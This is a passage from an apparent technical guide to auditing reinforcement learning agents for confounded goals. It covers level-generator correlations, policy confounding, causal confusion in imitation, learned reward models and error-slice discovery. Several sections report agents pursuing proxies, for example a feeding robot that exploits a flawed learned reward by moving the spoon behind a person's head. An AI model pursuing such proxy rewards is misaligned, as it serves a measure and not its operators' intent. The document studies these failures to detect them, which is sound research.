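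Features also become correlated when the generator derives them from the same earlier choice. In Leaper, the player crosses lanes of traffic and then a river, and the numbers of road lanes and water lanes are positively correlated. This correlation is harmless because the player has to cross every lane. A shared choice would matter if it also affected the target. For example, if a difficulty setting determined both the color of the walls and the corner that held the target, the agent could navigate by wall color. An auditor can find these shared choices by looking for variables that several later lines of code use.

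### What the screen adds

The part of the program that draws the level can add features that play no role in the game. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a platform game. The researchers rewarded agents for horizontal progress, training them on 47 levels and testing them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner. They also highlighted clouds and background textures, perhaps because these move backward as the character moves forward.

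They then hid everything except the scoreboard. An agent trained on this picture alone still reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training on the full image. When they instead covered the scoreboard during training, average reward in the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains of 8% and 11% are probably real. But the agents probably used the timer more as a cue than as a goal. Each level plays out the same way every time, so an agent can use the time on the clock to choose its next move.

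Hiding parts of the input can also measure how much an agent can score by relying on a generator's fixed rules. To find out what score is trivially achievable in each Procgen game, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies that could not see the screen. In CoinRun, such a policy scored 5 out of 10, which means it got the coin in about half of the levels. In the hard version of Jumper, where the carrot can be in any direction, it scored only 1 out of 10. A high blind score does not always indicate a confound. A blind policy scored 4 out of 10 in the hard version of Maze, where the cheese is in a random place but some mazes are only three cells wide.

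### Small sets of levels

Song and colleagues describe an observation as a combination of f(s), which shows the underlying state s in the same way in every level, and g_θ(s), which depends on the level θ and is irrelevant to the task. An auditor can use this distinction to predict whether generating more levels will weaken a confound. CoinRun's confound comes from a rule that holds in every level, so more levels don't weaken it. Features such as the background pattern can mislead an agent only if it trains on a limited number of levels, where they correlate with something useful by chance.

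For instance, suppose the target is equally likely to be on the left or right of each level, and the levels have 1,000 other yes-or-no features unrelated to it. In a set of 10 levels, about two of these features would predict the target's side perfectly. In a set of 20, the expected number is 0.002.

Partial correlations last longer. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent trained on 200 levels of Ninja, another Procgen platform game. Two of the levels began identically except for their colors. The agent needed 24 steps to finish the level with a black background and 50 to finish the blue one. Both end in a reward of 10, but later rewards count for less, so the true value at the start is slightly higher in the shorter level. With the discount factor of 0.999 per step that Cobbe and colleagues use, the values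 would be about 9.8 and 9.5. The agent also estimated a higher value for the black level, although only the colors distinguished the two opening scenes. Agents often use one network both to estimate future reward and to choose moves, and Raileanu and Fergus argue that features like background color can then affect behavior in new levels.

An agent can also combine features to recognize each level individually. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the optimal policy for a finite set of levels does this, then replays the best moves for that level from memory. The number of levels needed to prevent this varies. In Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well in new levels as in familiar ones. Song and colleagues showed networks only the irrelevant part of the image in a simple control task. One network could memorize 30 levels but not 50,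 while a larger network of a different design could not memorize even two.

The auditor should tabulate both the levels that the agent trained on and a large fresh sample. This is easy in CoinRun because a number called a seed completely determines each level, as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. A correlation that appears in the 200 training levels but not in 100,000 fresh ones is due to chance, and training on more levels should remove it. A correlation that appears in both comes from the generator's rules, and removing it requires changing the code.

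### Training that changes the mix

A *curriculum* chooses training levels based on how the agent is doing, so the mix of levels the agent trains on can differ from the mix the generator usually produces. For example, the regret-based methods of Abdel Sadek and colleagues usually trained agents on distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. Calculating α from the generator alone would therefore have understated the evidence those agents received against the proxy.

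A curriculum can also create a misleading correlation by changing the mix of training levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this change *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. They imagine a self-driving car that trains on icy roads more often than it will meet them, because ice is difficult and the car has more to learn there. Since ice is hard to see in advance, the car learns to expect it and drives slowly in fair weather. They show that if the curriculum leaves out no kind of level, the shift changes the best policy only when the agent can't tell from its observations which situation it is in. That condition would not hold for a piece of cheese in plain view, but the cheese's position still matters to an audit because the mix determines how much reward an imperfect agent loses by ignoring the cheese.

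Auditors can log every level the agent trains on and recalculate α at intervals, since an average over the whole run can hide a long period without any distinguishing levels. The log has to separate training from evaluation, because the replay method that Jiang and colleagues build on plays each new level once to estimate the agent's regret, without training the agent on it. Frequent checks are practical even in large projects. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of session records from 147 training environments every one to three days.

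### A constructed example: the red ring

In this invented example, a generator produces mazes in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a red ring. In 95% of its draws, the generator puts the ring in the top-right cell, which it always keeps accessible, and in the rest it picks a random cell. It usually places a lamp in the same cell as the ring. It adds several blue squares at random and starts the agent fairly close to the ring so that the agent can finish in time. Finally, it rejects any maze in which the agent can't reach the ring.

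The auditor generates 10,000 mazes that pass the filter and, treating the lamp as scenery and not as an object, obtains this table:

| Feature of the ring | Share of mazes | Candidate proxy | Exceptions | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the top-right cell | 98% | Go to the top-right cell | 200 | 0.02 |
| In the same cell as the lamp | 95% | Go to the lamp | 500 | 0.05 |
| Nearest object to the start | 90% | Go to the nearest object | 1,000 | 0.10 |
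| Only red thing | 100% | Go to the red thing | 0 | 0 |
| Only ring | 100% | Go to the ring | 0 | 0 |

These values of α assume that every exception is a distinguishing level. A maze is not a distinguishing level if the only route to the top-right cell passes through the ring, because an agent heading for the corner would collect the ring anyway. The auditor can check a few dozen exceptions by hand to see how often this happens.

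The first row differs from what the code suggests. The generator puts the ring outside the corner in 5% of its draws, but the filter rejects about 60% of these mazes because walls enclose the ring. Only 2% of the accepted mazes are exceptions, so someone who read the code without sampling would overestimate α by a factor of 2.5. The third row appears nowhere in the code. It results from starting the agent close to the ring, and the auditor finds it only because the table includes distances.

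For the last two rows, the code is better evidence than the sample. Finding no exceptions in 10,000 mazes is consistent with a true exception rate of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. If a rarely used part of the code added a red square to one maze in 100,000, a sample of this size would miss it about 90% of the time. The code rules out exceptions because no line creates a second ring or a second red object. More mazes from this generator therefore cannot separate "red" from "ring" unless the designers add blue rings and red squares.

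The auditor should also check whether the same mazes are exceptions in different rows. For example, the proxy "go to the top-right cell, or to the lamp if that cell is empty" fails in only ten mazes if the cell is empty in all 200 exceptions in the first row and the lamp is with the ring in 95% of those. Its α is then 0.001, much lower than for either of the goals it combines, and a table that lists one feature at a time would not show it.

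## Which confounds does the agent's own behavior create?

An agent's experience can be confounded even if the level generator has no suspicious correlations, because the agent learns only from the states it visits, and its policy determines which states it visits. Suppose a corridor has a key near one end and a locked door at the other, and the agent always fetches the key first. Whenever it stands near the door, it has the key. The rules allow it to arrive without the key, but it never does, so it can learn to act on its location and ignore whether it has the key.

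Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must go to the goal of the same color at the far end. The right goal earns 1 point, the wrong one costs 1 point, and every step costs 0.1. The agent sees the signal only at the start, but its network receives a record of recent observations, so it can remember the color. The confound develops in four stages:

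1. At first, the agent wanders. It may be anywhere in the maze after either signal, so only the signal identifies the right goal.
2. The agent learns the shortest route to each goal, which runs along the top of the maze after a green signal and along the bottom after a purple one.
3. Once the agent keeps to these routes, it is at the top only after a green signal. Its location now predicts the right goal as well as the signal does.
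4. Further training on the same two routes gives no reward for remembering the signal, so the network can stop using it.

The agents trained in the maze with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Ice was then added to the middle of the maze, which made them slide from the top route to the bottom one or the reverse. After sliding, they could no longer choose the right goal. They could have walked the same path in the original maze, so their failure came from an unfamiliar trajectory rather than a new kind of level.

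### The definition

The formal definition compares what the agent experiences with what the rules allow. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that the network uses. Φ is confounded by the policy π if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs in predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward in states that the policy visits. On the right, "do" means setting the features to these values by intervention and considering every state that shares them, visited or not. If Φ contains only the agent's location, the reward at the green goal is always +1 on the left. On the right it can be +1 or −1, because the signal could have been purple.

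An auditor can use mutual information to track how such a confound grows. In this invented example, the two signals are equally common, and the auditor records the agent's row halfway through the maze.

| Stage of training | In top row after green | In top row after purple | Information about the signal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Late | 100% | 0% | 1 |

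The generator is the same in all three rows of the table, so a sample of levels would look the same at every stage.

Suau and colleagues also checked whether the network had stopped using the signal. They switched the signal from green to purple in the network's record of observations and measured how much the probabilities of its next moves changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell, which showed that the agent had learned to use the signal late in the maze. The agent then learned to ignore the signal there, and the effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000. By then, the effect at the starting cell had grown.

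Policy confounding can occur without memory. In another of their environments, Diversion, the agent can always see its row and column, but its best route never leaves the top row, so it learns to ignore its row. A feature with no role in the task can also become useful when an agent always makes the same moves, as the timer may have for Song and colleagues' *Sonic* agents.

### Imitating an expert

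In *imitation learning*, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest version, *behavioral cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's situation. The expert's behavior creates the confound, which becomes visible when the agent starts to act on its own.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for more than a moment, so the light is already on in most of the recorded images in which the driver is braking. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will therefore predict the driver's actions well. But when the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to attend to what the driver was braking for,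 such as a pedestrian.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" added the expert's previous action to the network's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The networks predicted the expert's actions in new recordings with almost no error, but when they controlled the agent themselves, they either needed many more demonstrations to do well than networks without this input or failed completely. In Pong, the added input improved the predictions but lowered the score.

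De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving study that have the same pattern. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.834 against 0.989). When driving, it covered only about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts were noisy. New recordings of the same expert can't reveal such a confound, because they contain it too. An auditor can instead remove a suspicious input and retrain the agent. If it then predicts the expert less well but performs better, the original agent was probably relying on a confounded feature.

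One remedy is to hide such inputs some of the time. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system whose designers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues found that hiding inputs at random helped in both control tasks but in only one of the three games. For their own method, they trained a single network that could run on any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and estimated which inputs went with higher reward. This method identified the correct inputs in the control tasks after tens of episodes. It works less well when each input mixes several features, as the pixels of an image do.

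The problem persists in recent robots. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang et al., 2026) studied tasks that require a robot to remember what has happened. In one, the robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed each time, so it needed to know how many it had already pressed. Training the network to predict that number improved its predictions on new recordings of the expert, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The paper concludes that the main problem was coverage, because expert recordings contain few mistakes and recoveries. Its remedy was to give the network only a few key moments from the past, such as each button press, so that many different histories looked alike. In real-world tests, this method's success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative.

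### Learning a reward from comparisons

When designers can't write down a reward function, they can train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of trajectories and then train an agent to maximize the model's output. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A is

P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the total reward the model gives a trajectory. As with Alice's flights, different reward functions can fit the recorded choices equally well.

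Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found such a confound in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Let d be the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimeters, counted as negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. A reward for closeness should fall as the absolute distance |d| grows. Nearly all recorded trajectories approached from the front, where d and |d| are equal, and the reward model learned to favor a low d. At 10 centimeters in front of the mouth, −d and −|d| are both −10. At 10 centimeters behind it, −|d| is still −10 but −d is +10, so the model rewarded moving the spoon behind the person's head.

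The training data came from a skilled policy with varying amounts of random movement. Pairing 324 trajectories in every possible way gave 52,326 comparisons, all labeled correctly using the true reward function. The reward model chose the better trajectory in 97.6% of test comparisons. A robot trained on the model's reward succeeded in 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for one trained on the true reward. The first robot scored higher than the second on the model's reward (277 against 124) but lower on the true reward (−27 against 129). It was therefore good at maximizing the reward it was trained on, and the fault was in the reward model.

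Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 raised the success rate in this task from 5.7% to 43.7% but didn't solve the problem. Results were worse in two other tasks. A robot arm that should have reached for a target spun around instead, and its success rate was 10.0%, compared with 82.7% for an arm trained on the true reward. A robot that should have scratched an itch succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% when trained on the true reward.

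In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model didn't help, because the confounded feature was a wrong version of a relevant one. A table of candidate features should therefore include variants of the correct feature, such as signed and absolute distances.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a task in which the agent's behavior alone creates the confound. An agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every good trajectory goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water coincides with success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. Their method chose which trajectories to compare to reduce the model's uncertainty the most. It had a higher average return than standard training in all six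 tasks, but the statistical evidence was modest because there were only five runs per task.

### Does more exploration remove these confounds?

If narrow experience creates the confounds, broader experience should remove them. Experiments by Suau and colleagues partly support this. PPO learns only from runs of the current policy, whereas another algorithm, DQN, learns from a *replay buffer* of past experience. In all three environments, PPO's performance off its usual route rose early in training, then fell as it settled on that route. DQN performed optimally both on and off its route. But in the T-Maze, DQN's performance off its usual route also declined when its buffer held 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000. DQN with the small buffer needed to act randomly 10% of the time to avoid this decline, and PPO did well when it acted randomly 20% of the time.

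Random actions did not help in Key2Door, the paper's version of the corridor with a key, probably because they seldom took the agent to the door without the key. Suppose the agent starts four cells to the left of the door and heads left for the key, but a random choice between left and right replaces 20% of its moves. It then moves right 10% of the time, so it goes straight to the door in only one of every 10,000 attempts on average.

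In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) found a similar limit when they used an agent's experience to learn which events in a game cause which. Food restored the agent's health, but the agent usually had a key by the time it ate, and the game sometimes displayed food that wasn't there. Having a key therefore seemed to improve health. To separate the key's effect from the food's, the agent had to use up the key on a chest and then eat. Random play and play aimed at the game's reward very rarely produced the correct causal model. This was true even in an environment with random layouts, because the food was always close to the key. Rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the current model predicted badly produced the correct model more often.

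They also prove that random play is enough if some causal model fits all possible data perfectly and there is unlimited time to collect it. But if only one sequence of 20 left-or-right choices leads to the revealing situation, random play finds it about once in a million attempts.

Collecting new data from the agent doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Tien and colleagues alternated 50 times between training the robot and updating the reward model, each time adding comparisons that involved ten of the robot's latest trajectories. The reward model still made few errors in tests, but the robot still performed poorly. Exploring with random moves can also be dangerous on a real machine, and enough of them can change which behavior is best.

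These results support a narrower version of the reply, that exploration removes a confound if the agent encounters situations that separate the features, and does so often enough to affect training. An auditor should count those situations, because their frequency is hard to infer from the amount of randomness.

The algorithm can also give rare situations more weight. An action's *advantage* is the return expected after it minus the average return expected in situations that the network treats as the same. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) proves that the advantage contains the factor 1 − P, where P is how often that exact state and action occur among those situations. If the agent has the key in 99% of its visits to a cell near the door and always moves right, the factor is 0.01 for the usual case and 0.99 for the rare one. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped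 with unfamiliar routes, while agents trained on expected returns alone did not. But PPO normally uses advantages too, and it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau found that the batch size and the scaling of advantages also affect which features an agent learns to use, so changing these settings is a reason to repeat an audit.

### Auditing trajectories

To find these confounds, the auditor needs a log of the agent's trajectories as well as a sample of levels. The log should include details such as the time elapsed and the agent's location, speed, previous action and inventory. The auditor can build the same table of correlations from the trained agent's trajectories and from a random policy's. If a correlation appears only in the trained agent's table, the agent's behavior created it.

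The auditor should save copies of the agent at intervals during training and audit each one, because an audit at the start can miss confounds that appear later. In the T-Maze, the location carries no information about the signal at first, and the network began to ignore the signal only after learning to use it. If the algorithm uses a replay buffer, the table should describe the buffer's contents, since old experience may still separate features that coincide in the latest runs. For imitation and learned rewards, the auditor also has to log what the agent does after training, because the original recordings contain too few of the situations in which the agent fails.

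Failures in those logs can be traced to the training data. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributes to a robot's success or failure. In one test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and it should have pulled vertically whenever another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls coincided with a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, and the upper book fell. *CUPID* identified those horizontal-pull demonstrations as harmful, and rebalancing the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

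When the log contains too few situations that separate two features, the designers can create them. In Key2Door, they could start some training episodes with the agent next to the door and without the key. One step would then give the agent the experience that random moves almost never provide. In the feeding task, they could add comparisons in which the spoon goes behind the person's head.

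## What do groups of similar errors reveal?

A log of failures can point to a confounded feature that nobody thought to list. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many chest X-rays of collapsed lungs show one, and some models trained to detect the condition learned to rely on the drain. They often miss collapsed lungs in X-rays without one. A single miss could have many causes, but an auditor who compares 50 of them side by side can more easily notice that the X-rays lack drains.

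A *slice* is a group of examples or levels that share a describable property, such as "collapsed lung, no drain". *Slice discovery* means searching for slices where a model does badly, without a predefined list of properties. Researchers developed most of the methods for classifiers, which assign a label to each input. But an agent with a perfectly confounded goal may make no informative errors in training.

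### Embed, slice, describe

*DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a three-step method. First, a network trained on pictures and captions turns each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. The same network can embed phrases, so the embedding of a photograph of a bird in flight is close to that of the words "bird in the sky".

The second step fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden groups and looks for the groups that make the data most probable. Ordinary clustering would use only the embedding z. Domino also uses the correct label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ, and maximizes

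Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

where S_j is group j and i runs over the examples. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count. At zero, the groups contain inputs that look alike, whether or not the classifier gets them right. At a very high value, all false alarms might end up in one group, however different they look. In between, a group tends to contain similar inputs that the classifier got wrong in the same way.

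In the third step, the method averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and searches thousands of phrases for the closest match. Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of misclassified birds might be "bird".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew a slice on which the classifier did badly. Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In some settings, the slice existed because the label was correlated with another attribute, which most closely resembles a confounded goal. For such slices in natural images, simply sorting examples by their correct and predicted labels worked better than Domino's mixture model. This is plausible because, if a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the cases it misses will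 be X-rays without a drain, so the misses already form the slice. An auditor can therefore start by grouping failures by their correct and predicted labels and looking through each group.

Domino's descriptions were less dependable. For correlation slices, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first in 41.0% of settings and in the top ten in 55.4%, so an auditor who read its top ten phrases would have missed the right one in almost half of the settings.

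### Errors with the same cause

A model can fail on similar-looking inputs for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) instead groups errors by the training examples behind them. The *influence* of a training example on a test example is an estimate of how the error on that test example would change if one retrained the model without the training example. Each test example has a list of influences, one for every training example, and two errors are "wrong for the same reason" if their lists are similar. These lists are as long as the training set, so the method, InfEmbed, compresses each to about 100 numbers before clustering them.

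For one image classifier, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analog clocks in the same group. The training images that most hurt the classifier's performance on this group all contained a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. Grouping by overall appearance would probably have separated the snakes from the clocks.

Wang and colleagues also planted a confound in X-rays that a classifier had to sort into five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays clean. In all three versions, the worst slice consisted of clean X-rays from that age group, and about 80% of the training examples that most hurt performance on it contained the planted signal. The method doesn't identify the signal, so a person has to work out from those examples what they have in common.

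### A perfect confound leaves no errors to group

The planted signal caused errors only because the test X-rays lacked it. An auditor can find a kind of error only if it occurs in the data they search, which Wang and colleagues list as a major limitation.

An agent's training levels may include none where following a proxy makes it fail at the intended goal. In CoinRun, the training failures of an agent that runs right are deaths and falls, so grouping them would show which obstacles are hard, but not whether the agent is pursuing the coin. The same problem arises for any candidate proxy whose α is zero.

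When α is small but positive, other failures can make the informative ones hard to find. Suppose an agent dies in 5% of levels and misses the target in every distinguishing level it survives. In 10,000 levels, it dies about 500 times. It also misses the target about 190 times if α = 0.02, which is enough to form a visible group, but only about twice if α = 0.0002.

A large network can also memorize the training examples where a confound doesn't hold, so its training errors barely reveal the confound. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, trained an image classifier on six kinds of object, each of which had a usual setting, such as grass for birds. About 95% of the training pictures showed the object in its usual setting. At its best training accuracy, the classifier did only 0.1 percentage points worse on the other training pictures than on these.

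To fix this, they trained a deliberately limited classifier, using strong *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, so that the network could learn only a simple rule. The gap in training accuracy rose to 23 points. They then grouped examples within each class, using both the embeddings and the limited classifier's scores for every class. They measured what share of a discovered group's ten most typical members belonged to the known slice. It was 0.62, compared with 0.27 for Domino. The methods tied on two datasets with fewer slices to find.

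The limited classifier's errors show which feature is easy to learn from the data, but the original network, which is the one under audit, may not rely on that feature. The method also needs exceptions in the data. If every bird stood on grass, no amount of weight decay would produce an error. An auditor could likewise train a smaller agent on the same levels and study where it fails, but only if some of those levels are distinguishing.

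The choice of evaluation data may explain a large difference between two tests of Domino. Both used Waterbirds, composite pictures in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Domino scored a perfect 1.0 in the tests by Yenamandra and colleagues, but only 0.53 with an ordinary network in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). The official validation set breaks the link between bird and background, so it supplies many informative errors. Konforti and colleagues replaced it with pictures from the training data, where such errors are rare, because they did not want the methods to benefit from knowledge of the confound. The two tests also differed in other ways, including the number of groups, so the validation set may not explain the whole difference.

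For an agent, the auditor usually has to create the errors. One way is to collect the rare distinguishing levels that the generator produces and run the agent on them many times. Another is to shift the levels mildly, such as by letting the cheese in a maze appear a few cells outside its usual region. A mild shift can reveal a proxy that the auditor hasn't thought of, particularly if it varies many of the generator's constants at once. The shift has to be mild enough that the agent stays competent, or most of the logged errors will be ordinary failures of skill.

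### Coherent groups and wrong hypotheses

A group of errors is useful only if somebody can work out what it means. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students with machine learning experience could do this. The students saw groups of photographs in which a network had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. Domino and another tool, PlaneSpot, had produced 40 of the groups, and 20 more were random samples of errors. Each student described 12 groups without knowing where they came from, which gave 180 hypotheses about where the network did badly.

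The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description, whether or not the network had failed on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Photographs matching the student's description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
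|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Its groups still led to wrong hypotheses roughly a quarter of the time, while the random samples, which need no special software, led to correct ones roughly a third of the time.

Hypotheses based on groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the tools select for errors. Suppose a network misses 20 giraffes standing behind trees but detects 180 others in the same position. A tool might collect the 20 misses, and "giraffes behind trees" would describe them perfectly, even though the network detects 90% of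 such giraffes. Checking a description therefore requires examining the successes that match it as well as the failures.

People also interpreted the same group differently. Three students saw each group, and for groups from the two tools, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time and all three disagreed 30% of the time. An auditor can use these differences by asking several people to describe each group and testing all their hypotheses, but with many groups, some will look meaningful by chance.

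Konforti and colleagues tried to make the descriptions more faithful to the network. Their method, CB-SLICE, works on *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict properties that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then choose a label from those predictions. It finds the properties whose predicted values most affect the label when changed, then uses them to group the errors and describe each group. In Waterbirds, the known confound was the background, but one group contained landbirds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, including all of those with a lake behind them. The model labeled about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors.

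CB-SLICE scored 0.83 on Waterbirds with one version of the model, compared with 0.62 for Domino. However, it can use only labeled properties, so an auditor who leaves out size would not find this combination. It also ranks the groups for the auditor to examine, based partly on how similar their members are. Given the user study, that ranking can save time but is not evidence that a hypothesis is correct.

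Once an auditor has a hypothesis, someone must decide which examples belong to the slice. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduced this work by having a program choose which examples a person labels. The program usually did best when it chose the examples it classified with the least confidence. In a collection of online comments, one slice needed 250 of a possible 12,504 labels to reach 85.8% accuracy, and several slices needed between 2% and 10% of the labels. Slices about a particular group, such as women or Christians, were easy to identify. Some slices based on readers' reactions, such as sadness, hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. People had defined all these slices in advance, so the experiments show how few labels it can take to identify the examples in a known slice, but not how to find a new one.

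### Failures of agents at work

An agent's failure follows a sequence of actions, and many different mistakes can lead to the same result. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that edit code, handle data and do similar computer work. After a failure, a language model describes the mistake, the condition that triggered it and a correction. The system then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected condition but change details such as the subject or file format. For example, if an agent analyzed a spreadsheet but stopped before saving its report, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the result. The same agent then attempts these tasks, which shows whether it repeats the mistake.

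Of the 119 explanations that reached this test, 25 had too few sibling tasks for a verdict. Among the other 94, only 20 counted as recurring behaviors, meaning the mistake appeared in at least two thirds of the siblings. For 26 others, the mistake recurred in a smaller share of siblings, and for 48 it never recurred. An explanation that fits one failed run is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do elsewhere. An auditor can test a candidate proxy the same way, by building new levels that keep the suspected feature and change everything else.

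Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of models and software and produced 536 descriptions of shared mistakes. Two people accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to a sample of failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar alternatives. These ratings show that the descriptions fit the failures, but they don't establish that the proposed causes are right.

The number of groups depends partly on how the errors are grouped. When Huang and colleagues linked failures only by the similarity of pairs, chains of links put 650 of 961 failures into one group. Requiring similarity across the whole group raised the number of groups from 23 to 505. *DISEIL* (2026) groups a robot's failures to decide which demonstration to request next. In a block-pushing task, it most often used three groups, but the number changed from round to round and was not a count of the ways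 the robot could fail. Combining several runs of the analysis can help. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) did this with written explanations of robot failures and recovered all eight failure types that experts had defined.

Some systems also compare failures with successes, which can help or hurt an audit. *PEARL* (2026) groups an agent's recent failures during training and discards any pattern that also appears among its successes. This suits its purpose of adjusting the agent's reward, since penalizing a pattern that often leads to success could do harm. In an audit, however, this filtering could discard evidence of a proxy. In CoinRun, the agent runs right both when it succeeds in training and when it fails because the coin is elsewhere. An auditor should keep behavior that appears in both groups and check what differed between the levels where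 the agent succeeded and those where it failed.

### Regression on a maze agent's choices

When an agent often succeeds and often fails, an auditor can use regression to find which features of a level predict its choice. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* did this with a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

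Only mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top-right corner, are informative about this choice. In the others, the cheese is on the way to the corner, so both goals lead to the same route. The first analysis used four distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was right in 83.3% of held-out mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the agent would reach it. The agent seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

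In a follow-up, Peli and Alex ran the agent in 10,000 mazes, of which 5,239 had a decision square. They used *logistic regression*, which models the probability p that the agent gets the cheese as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

where each x is a distance and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. A negative coefficient means that the agent is less likely to get the cheese when that distance is greater. Guessing the more common outcome every time was right in 71.4% of cases.

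Six of 11 distance measures, each tested alone, predicted the outcome better than the baseline, all with negative coefficients. A single regression using all six was right 84.1% of the time.

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner region, straight line | 77.5% | 0.282 |
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 |
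| Cheese to decision square, in steps | 75.4% | −1.200 |
| Cheese to corner region, in steps | 73.5% | −0.003 |
| Cheese to corner square, in steps | 73.2% | 1.142 |

Taken literally, the last row means that the agent prefers cheese that is a longer walk from the corner. Yet the same distance had a negative coefficient when it was the only predictor. Such reversals can happen when predictors are strongly correlated. If two distances were always equal, coefficients of −1 and −1 would give the same predictions as −3 and +1, so both pairs would fit the data equally well. If the distances are nearly equal, the signs can depend on chance variation in the sample.

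The two distances from the cheese to the decision square had a correlation of 0.886. The *variance inflation factor* measures how much correlation between predictors increases the variance of an estimated coefficient. With two predictors whose correlation is r, it is 1 / (1 − r²), which is about 4.65 here. Peli and Alex treated values above 4 as a warning. The standard error, the usual measure of a coefficient's uncertainty, is the square root of the variance, so it is more than twice what it would be if the distances were uncorrelated.

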